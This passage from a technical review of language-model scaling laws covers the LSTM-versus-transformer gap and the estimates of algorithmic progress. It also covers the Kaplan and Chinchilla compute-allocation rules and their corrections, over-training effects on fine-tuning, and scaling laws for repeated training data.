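The study shows that scaling laws can fail when the architecture changes, but its headline figure comes from extending scaling laws far beyond the data. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but the exponents differ by only 0.026, and small changes in that difference have large effects at 65,000 times the fitted range. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference by 25% in each direction while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the coefficient, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This wider range overstates the uncertainty because it includes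 curves that don't match the losses the team measured.

The choice of floor matters less. Values from 1.6 to 2.2 had relatively little effect on the exponents or on the total.

The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, which is a more serious worry. The team used short runs to search for the best learning rate at 11 sizes of each architecture, but kept most other settings fixed. They found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's slope. Transformers have had years of such tuning. The earlier finding that a scaling law can appear or vanish with the amount of tuning strengthens this concern, particularly for models this small.

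Learning from only 32 tokens at a time may also have held the LSTMs back, because it limits how well they can learn to keep information for longer. But both architectures used text sequences of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found the transformer's advantage later in a much longer context, so longer sequences might have widened the gap.

A single layer was reasonable at the sizes tested. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every scale and had a shallower slope, and one layer roughly matches Droppo and Elibol's finding that LSTMs work best with about 256 units of width per layer. But by that rule, a much larger LSTM should have many layers, so the line extended to 2023 describes a one-layer design that would be a poor choice at that size. The small runs cannot show how much better a deep LSTM would have done.

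Exponents also vary widely between studies of the same architecture. Gundlach and colleagues cite transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 from one earlier group and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer. That spread is wider than the gap between the LSTM and the transformer, so only comparisons within one experiment are informative. In such comparisons, transformers had the steeper slope on both speech and text, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure. The factor of 352, however, could easily be several times too high or too low.

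### The historical estimate of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, approached the question through the historical record. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. Without the floor, which they left out of most versions, it reads:

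L = A(Ne^(pt))^(-α) + B(De^(qt))^(-β)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the annual rates at which methods make parameters and data more effective. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, reaching the same loss in 2023 would take about 1/22,000 of the compute it took in 2014.

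Ho and colleagues themselves called this a naive extrapolation. They saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data and warned that some innovations might help large models far more than small ones. Their formula cannot represent that, because in it a year of progress multiplies every model's effective size by the same factor.

The same restriction affects their estimate for the transformer. They allowed transformers a proportionally lower reducible loss but gave them the same exponents as other designs, and obtained a multiplier of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP, with a 95% range of 3.2 to 28. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a factor of 352 at a similar budget. They also credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60 for the transformer, but that number comes from an earlier translation experiment that Ho and colleagues cite. Versions of the historical formula with exponents that change over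 time fitted almost as well as the preferred one, so we cannot tell from the record of published models whether the slope changed.

Whitfill (2025) raised a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Developers decide how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data and underestimates progress. If better methods let them compete with less data, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5.

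Whitfill suspects overestimation because Ho and colleagues found a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by that exponent, so as a first pass, using the experimental value makes the rate about nine times smaller. If this correction applied to the entire annual rate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold, which is less than the transformer alone achieved in small experiments. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One plausible reason is the missing floor, since omitting it lowers a fitted exponent, although Ho and colleagues report that including it made no practical difference to their halving time.

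Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 3,360-fold gain over the same period corresponds to about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 for the historical estimate. The totals differ by a factor of 6.5, well within the uncertainty of either method. This rough agreement weakly supports both, because one method assumes that the gains do not depend on scale and the other attributes most of them to scale.

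### Progress depends on the baseline

When two recipes have different exponents, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older recipe is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in compute, which grows steadily. The series shows algorithmic progress of about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, even though its design never changes, because an LSTM needs an increasingly large multiple of the transformer's compute to match its performance. Annual progress is zero when the baseline is a dense transformer, which they assume always needs twice the compute.

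A historical trend measured against old models can therefore continue even if current methods stop improving. It would also slow if compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept working as before. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research group Forethought, quantifies the difference using an earlier version of the study. In that version, methods improved efficiency by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 as compute budgets rose along their historical path. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the same methods improved it by a factor of 155. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second, where most of the progress came from the one-time switch to transformers.

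Forethought points out that this does not settle how fast methods would improve under a future limit on compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than usually estimated, which is a reason to lower the forecast. But if each new scale makes different inventions possible, past rates are a poor guide to what researchers would find with much more compute than they have today.

### Newer challengers to the transformer

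Several newer designs return to a fixed-size memory but, unlike the classic LSTM, can process many tokens of a training text in parallel. They include state-space models, linear attention and xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. Hybrid models combine these layers with ordinary attention, which is still better at retrieving exact details from earlier text.

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, ran by far the largest of these comparisons, with 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At every budget, xLSTM had a lower loss than a Llama 2-style transformer. Like the transformer's, its exponent stayed constant as the ratio of training tokens to parameters rose from 22 to 2,200. This makes xLSTM's own curve more dependable, but it does not show that its slope differs from the transformer's.

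The explanation Beck and colleagues suggest for xLSTM's lead points more to a saving in compute than to faster learning. At the best size for each compute budget, both architectures fell close to a single line relating loss to the number of parameters. Because xLSTM uses less compute to handle context, the same budget can train a larger model. This saving grows with context length, so a multiplier measured at one length, 8,192 tokens in the main experiments, does not apply at another. The transformers also used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's, and some of the team work at NXAI, the company developing xLSTM, so a comparison with a separately tuned transformer would be a useful check.

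*Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports fitted curves of loss against compute for models with different proportions of linear and ordinary attention. The hybrids had lower losses than the pure transformer throughout, and a mix of seven linear layers to one ordinary layer did well at high compute budgets. If the best mix changes with budget, the curves cannot all have the same slope, but the differences could still be small.

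Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made a larger-scale comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. At the Allen Institute for AI, they replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the design of Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with recurrent ones. They kept the training setup nearly the same and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Those savings correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.5 and 2. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was worse at code and general question answering, but it led in every main category after a further stage of training on selected data.

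Merrill and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on smaller models and concluded that hybrids scale more efficiently. Their theoretical explanation is that a model able to represent more kinds of computation can learn more from the same data. The 7-billion-parameter comparison cannot show whether the advantage grows with scale, because it covers only one model size. So far, the clearest results for the new designs are lower losses at equal compute. The evidence for a steeper slope is weaker than it is for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

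## From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's: a wrong extrapolation with no new architecture

A scaling law can also mislead developers who keep the same architecture. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted a rule for how to spend a training budget on transformers, and several companies followed it when they built their largest models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that these models were too large for their budgets and were trained on too little text.

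Both teams asked how large a model should be, and how much text it should see, when the compute is fixed. Because C ≈ 6ND, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens the budget can pay for. A model that is too small cannot learn everything its text could teach it, and one that is too large sees too little text. The compute-optimal split lies somewhere between, and both teams used power laws to describe how it changes with the budget:

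N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1-a)

The best number of tokens per parameter therefore scales as C^(1-2a). It stays constant if a is 0.5 and falls as compute grows if a is larger.

### Kaplan's rule and the models it shaped

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, a thousand times more compute should be used to train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times more text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data."

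OpenAI applied this analysis to GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), this was why it trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in Kaplan's experiments, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. It could have used more, since those tokens were only 12.8% of the text it had collected, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). Microsoft and Nvidia trained a larger model on fewer tokens. Their Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens.

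Gopher was still smaller than the rule implied. For its budget, Kaplan's formula gives roughly 480 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways:

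- **Lowest loss along the training curves.** They trained each model size for four different lengths and found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
- **Parabolas at fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained a range of model sizes at each. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the losses, whose lowest point marks the best size. This gave a = 0.49.
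- **A formula for the loss.** They fitted the two-term law from the first section to the final losses of all the runs. This gave a = 0.46.

The published formula is:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At the best split, shifting a little compute between parameters and data leaves the loss unchanged. With 6ND fixed, this happens when α times the penalty for limited size equals β times the penalty for limited data, where α and β are the exponents on N and D. Solving for N gives a = β/(α + β). Before rounding, α was 0.339 and β was 0.285, so a is 0.46.

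All three estimates implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For Gopher's budget, they put the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. That budget was about 190 times the largest one in the parabola fits, so the recommended size was a long extrapolation too.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about as much compute as training Gopher, roughly 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The published formula predicts the following losses:

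| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By this formula, more than 80% of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss by about 0.03, but its extra training text lowered it by about 0.09.

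Chinchilla also beat Gopher on benchmarks. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. In 2021, 73 forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early by splitting the same compute budget differently. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it had a quarter as many parameters.

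The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer, altered the tokenizer slightly and adjusted the data mix. Two large runs also can't show that 70 billion parameters was the best choice, only that it was better than 280 billion.

A smaller experiment tested Kaplan's rule more directly. At 10^21 FLOP, the rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, while the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

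### Why Kaplan's rule failed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan's result. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it until training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule, 131 billion tokens long, and treated losses partway through it as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate had barely fallen by then, so these losses were higher than they would have been if each schedule had matched the length of its run.

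Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that the schedule's decay had little effect on the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, because the curves looked cleaner without them. They also left out the compute for the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token. These omissions matter mainly in small models. By Pearce and Song's estimate, a model with 1 million counted parameters has nearly 5 million uncounted ones, while a model with 1 billion has only about 47 million. The counted part therefore grows faster than the whole model, which makes the exponent too high.

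Pearce and Song rewrote Chinchilla's loss formula in terms of Kaplan's count and simulated models in Kaplan's size range. A power law fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used for the formula. They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

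*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) found the same counting error and two problems with Kaplan's training setup. First, the warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At low compute budgets, the best training length was close to that or shorter, so small models needed extra text to get through the warmup. Second, each update used a batch of about 524,000 tokens, so small models got only a few hundred updates.

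Porian and colleagues first reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the problems one at a time on two collections of web text.

| Corrections, added in order | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
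| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the familiar 0.73 came from a later adjustment for batch size. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but left the other two faults in place, they got 0.72, close to Kaplan's adjusted figure.

Both papers identify parameter counting as the largest single problem, but they differ on how much it explains. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to counting at small scale. Porian and colleagues also needed the long warmup to reproduce 0.73, and poor tuning to reproduce the raw exponent. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on warmup and tuning because they worked at roughly Kaplan's scale, with about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the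 older explanation, which traces Kaplan's error to extrapolating from early training, before the models had converged, and does not mention the parameter count.

All these faults affected small models most and faded as the models grew. They therefore changed the slope of the fitted line rather than just shifting it, and the error grew the further the line was extrapolated. Kaplan's data still fitted a power law very well. A 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues found a similar exponent in other domains, which made the rule look more general. But Porian and colleagues point out that this study had the same counting error and long warmup, so it was not an independent check.

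Researchers can still use small training runs to predict the best model size for a much larger compute budget, if they train the small models properly and count their compute correctly. After making all the corrections, Porian and colleagues extrapolated from runs of at most 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, about 23,000 times larger. Their predicted best size was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

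### The errors in Chinchilla's own formula

Chinchilla's loss formula also had a problem, because it didn't match the results of the other two methods. It put the optimum at about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while they put it at about 20. In the worked example, the penalty for limited data was still about twice the penalty for limited size, so the formula predicted that an even smaller model trained on more text would do better.

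Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the mismatch at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They recovered 240 usable data points from a published chart by reading each point's position and color, then fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The original fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it found the best constants. They later confirmed this. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error, raising the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

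The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate was 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The new fit supports the choice of Chinchilla's size. Its optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, and the two penalties for Chinchilla are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each. But the predicted advantage over Gopher is about half as large as before, with a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla.

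The formulas diverge more at larger scales. For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, the optimum under the original formula, with unrounded constants, is about 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens under the new one. The original formula also predicts a loss of about 1.79, which is below the new formula's floor of 1.82, so if the new fit is right, no amount of compute would reach that loss with this recipe.

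In their reconstruction, Besiroglu and colleagues could read each loss from the chart's color scale only to within about 0.01. They also left out five runs that used very little data for their model size, which the formula fitted badly. Including those runs raised the recommended ratio to about 26 tokens per parameter and made the constants less certain.

### Why the loss forecast survived

Kaplan's prediction that loss would keep falling smoothly with compute held up much better than the advice on how to allocate that compute. GPT-3 extended the measured trend by two orders of magnitude, and its loss stayed close to the predicted line.

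The forecast could succeed despite the bad advice because loss is not very sensitive to how compute is split between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Gopher was about four times the best size. By the new formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute, yet at equal compute the two losses would have differed by little more than 1%. A developer can therefore waste half its compute without an obvious sign of it on a chart of loss against compute. The waste grows with scale if developers keep following Kaplan's rule, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain in compute efficiency from abandoning it at 3.7 times by 2023.

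Luck may also have helped. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the long warmup and large batches made the small models' losses too high, while leaving out the output layer undercounted their compute. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from the flawed method almost matched the corrected one.

Loss still fell smoothly as compute grew, but not according to Kaplan's formula. That formula set no floor on loss and had an exponent of about 0.05, while the two versions of Chinchilla's formula imply exponents of 0.155 and 0.178 for reducible loss, the part above the floor. Pearce and Song showed that these figures are compatible. They simulated losses from Chinchilla's formula in Kaplan's range of model sizes, counted parameters as Kaplan did, and fitted a curve without a floor, which gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

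Kaplan and colleagues warned that their laws must eventually break down. Their rule increased training data with compute, C, only as about C^0.27, but their measurements of overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended. They calculated that the laws would contradict each other at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that this point might mark the limit of what transformers could learn from text. The correct conclusion was that the rule's data exponent was too low.

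### Is 20 tokens per parameter a constant?

The best number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale only if a is exactly 0.5. If a is 0.46, it rises by about 70% for every thousandfold increase in compute, and if a is 0.58, it falls to about a third of its previous value over the same increase.

Most direct replications have found exponents near 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on C4 web text and 0.53 on computer code. In Porian and colleagues' fully corrected experiments, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed between 14 and 16 on RefinedWeb and between 11 and 22 on OpenWebText2 as compute rose about 2,000-fold. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the result holds up under sizable perturbations.

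Other teams have found different ratios of tokens to parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that better data favors larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, and it measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found a higher optimal ratio than Chinchilla's and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and did not see the effect. MiniCPM's developers also relied on fitting a loss formula, the method that went wrong in the original Chinchilla analysis.

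Meta's small runs for Llama 3 pointed to about 41 tokens per parameter at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Chinchilla's ratio. Meta used different data and a different tokenizer, so this does not necessarily mean that the best ratio rises with scale. But Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of such a rise in their own experiments. The best model size grew more slowly at high compute than a single power law implied, and they warned that even their recommended models might be too large.

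The statistical uncertainty is also large. Besiroglu and colleagues found the Chinchilla data compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more. The parabola method may also be biased. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic errors in it.

Researchers are also still revising the loss formula. The version in *Skaling* couples model size and data, an idea taken from Kaplan's formula. On the farthest extrapolation from one large set of runs, it was barely better than Chinchilla's.

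Twenty tokens per parameter is therefore a reasonable starting point for a dense transformer trained on fresh web text, but a developer planning a very large run would need to remeasure the ratio with the intended recipe. The ratio minimizes only training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who care about the cost of running a model often use far more tokens per parameter, as Meta did with about 1,875 for Llama 3 8B.

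## Training past the optimum: over-training, repeated text and better data

A dense model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it processes or generates, so serving a popular model can take more compute than training it. Soon after DeepMind published Chinchilla's rule, developers began to reduce this serving compute by over-training, which means training smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends.

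Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, would reach Chinchilla's loss with about 3.65 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but running the model would take half as much per token, so the smaller model would need less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter |
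|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 290 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | About 39 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | About 1,875 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B (2026) | Up to about 860 |

Meta went far past the optimum only with its smaller Llama 3 models.

### Predicting over-trained models

Researchers had fitted most scaling laws to models trained near the optimum, so over-trained models fell outside the tested range. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) checked whether the laws still held for over-trained models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web-text datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

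If the exponents for parameters and data are equal, the Chinchilla formula can be rewritten in terms of compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(-η))C^(-η)

Here η is half the shared exponent. M changes only the coefficient, so over-training should raise the curve without changing its slope. The experiments matched this prediction from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. With the constants for RedPajama text, a model of any scale trained at 640 tokens per parameter needs about 3.3 times as much compute as one trained at 20 to reach the same loss.

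For the main test, Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to five training runs, using models with 11 million to 411 million parameters. Only one run, with the smallest model, was over-trained. They then predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss, an error equivalent to changing the compute by a factor of about 1.2.

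That result was for loss on C4 text. On held-out text from RedPajama, its training data, the model did better than predicted, and the prediction was off by 15.4%. Gadre and colleagues suspect this is because a long run is more likely to include near-copies of the test text. Predictions were also unreliable at only five tokens per parameter, and for code when the models had trained on C4.

Average task scores were also predictable, though the fit needed more compute. The forecast of the over-trained model's average error rate on 17 tasks was off by 3.6%. Scores on individual tasks were much harder to predict. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama, the forecast was off by 0.05% on the average but by 26% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage.

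*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* extended such forecasts to larger models. It used small runs, with 1% of the target models' compute, to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Both forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. These models had about 570 and 385 tokens per parameter, well below the ratio for Llama 3 8B. At higher ratios, Beck and colleagues' transformers kept a constant slope, but *Skaling* reported systematic errors.

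### When longer training makes fine-tuning worse

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Over-training can make this step less effective.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned versions of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on some general benchmarks. It performed at about the level of a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

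The proposed explanation is that longer training makes a model's parameters more fragile. In experiments with models of 15 million to 90 million parameters, adding the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so at some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of extra pretraining.

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models were trained on at most about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began above 2,000. Llama 3 8B's ratio is much closer to 2,000, so the result for the larger OLMo models is weak evidence that Llama 3 8B avoids the effect.

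Later work attributes the fragility to training settings as well as the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace it to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. As the rate falls, the model settles where small changes to its parameters raise the loss more steeply. They also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. Among versions that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability.

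Learning-rate decay may not fully explain why longer training makes models more fragile. In Springer and colleagues' small experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, and longer runs still produced more fragile models. But longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so these results do not rule out Rofin and colleagues' explanation.

Weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, also matters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) pretrained nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different learning rates and weight decay, then fine-tuned each on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay in pretraining improved results after fine-tuning. The version that performed best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. A developer that chooses a recipe only by extrapolating pretraining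 loss could therefore choose one that gives worse results after fine-tuning.

### How many times a model can reuse its text

Over-training needs a lot of text, and some languages and subjects have little. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the Chinchilla formula treats every token as new.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repetition costs. Their law replaces the number of training tokens with a smaller effective number:

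D' = U + UR*(1 - e^(-R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The law discounts parameters in the same way when a model is too large for its training text.

With R* at 15, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. The limit, however many passes are made, is 16 times as much. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that returns diminish quickly after about 16 passes.

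The law cannot describe overfitting, where a model learns its training text so closely that it gets worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues observed overfitting, and their law greatly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 passes over the same text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text loses its value sooner than the 2023 law predicts. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. But for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The 2023 law puts that point at about 25 passes. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, which probably made repetition more harmful.

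Their finding is still compatible with the advice about four passes, because near the optimum the loss changes so slowly with data that repeated tokens can lose much of their value with little effect on the loss. The safe number of passes also depends on model size. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to about 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed near 4.

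The effect of repeating data also depends on the type of text and the order of repetition, which a scaling law that counts only passes would miss. Computer code tolerated less repetition than books. Repeating each part of the dataset several times in a row, rather than going through the whole dataset each time, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the parts within each pass changed it by less than 0.01.

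### Newer laws for repeated text

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that includes overfitting:

L = E + (L₀ - E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/U^δ

T is the total number of tokens, including repeats, and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its unique text. When h is small and all the text is new and plentiful, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

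They tested it on nine sets of training runs, including image and physics models. For each set, they held out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most unique data, about 10% of the runs in most cases. The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, usually by a factor of about 1.5 over the next best. The following errors are approximate percentages of the loss:

| Runs and what was held out | Chinchilla formula | Muennighoff and colleagues | Bryant and Liu |
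|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues' repeated text, highest compute | 9.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' repeated text, most unique data | 10.9 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Gadre and colleagues' over-trained models, highest compute | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Short children's stories, highest compute | 16.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |

The last row is one of the two tests it lost, and comes from Bryant and Liu's only new experiment on language. The formula predicts the lowest loss reached during training, so it applies only if developers stop training before overfitting sets in.

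*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. The simplest version of the penalty is PRN/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes over the data, and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token.

They tested their law by training the model it recommended and the models that rival laws recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, which gave a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff and colleagues' law recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 2.96, and the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 2.88. This last model was more than twice as large as any in the main set of runs, which makes this a better test than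 a close fit to existing data. The new law also gave the lowest loss at the two smaller budgets.

But the law's constants depended heavily on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues themselves found that increasing weight decay tenfold reduced the repetition penalty by about 70%. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) then showed that, for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the law makes the odd prediction that the best achievable loss rises as the compute budget grows beyond 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP.

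Baron and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping weight decay and the learning rate the same at every scale. In their experiments, the best weight decay grew with both model size and the number of passes. They also trained ensembles, groups of separate models whose predictions are averaged. The older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. The new one reached 3.27 at that budget and less than 3.20 at 10^20, and the scaling-law predictions for it held at budgets up to 12 times larger than those used for fitting.

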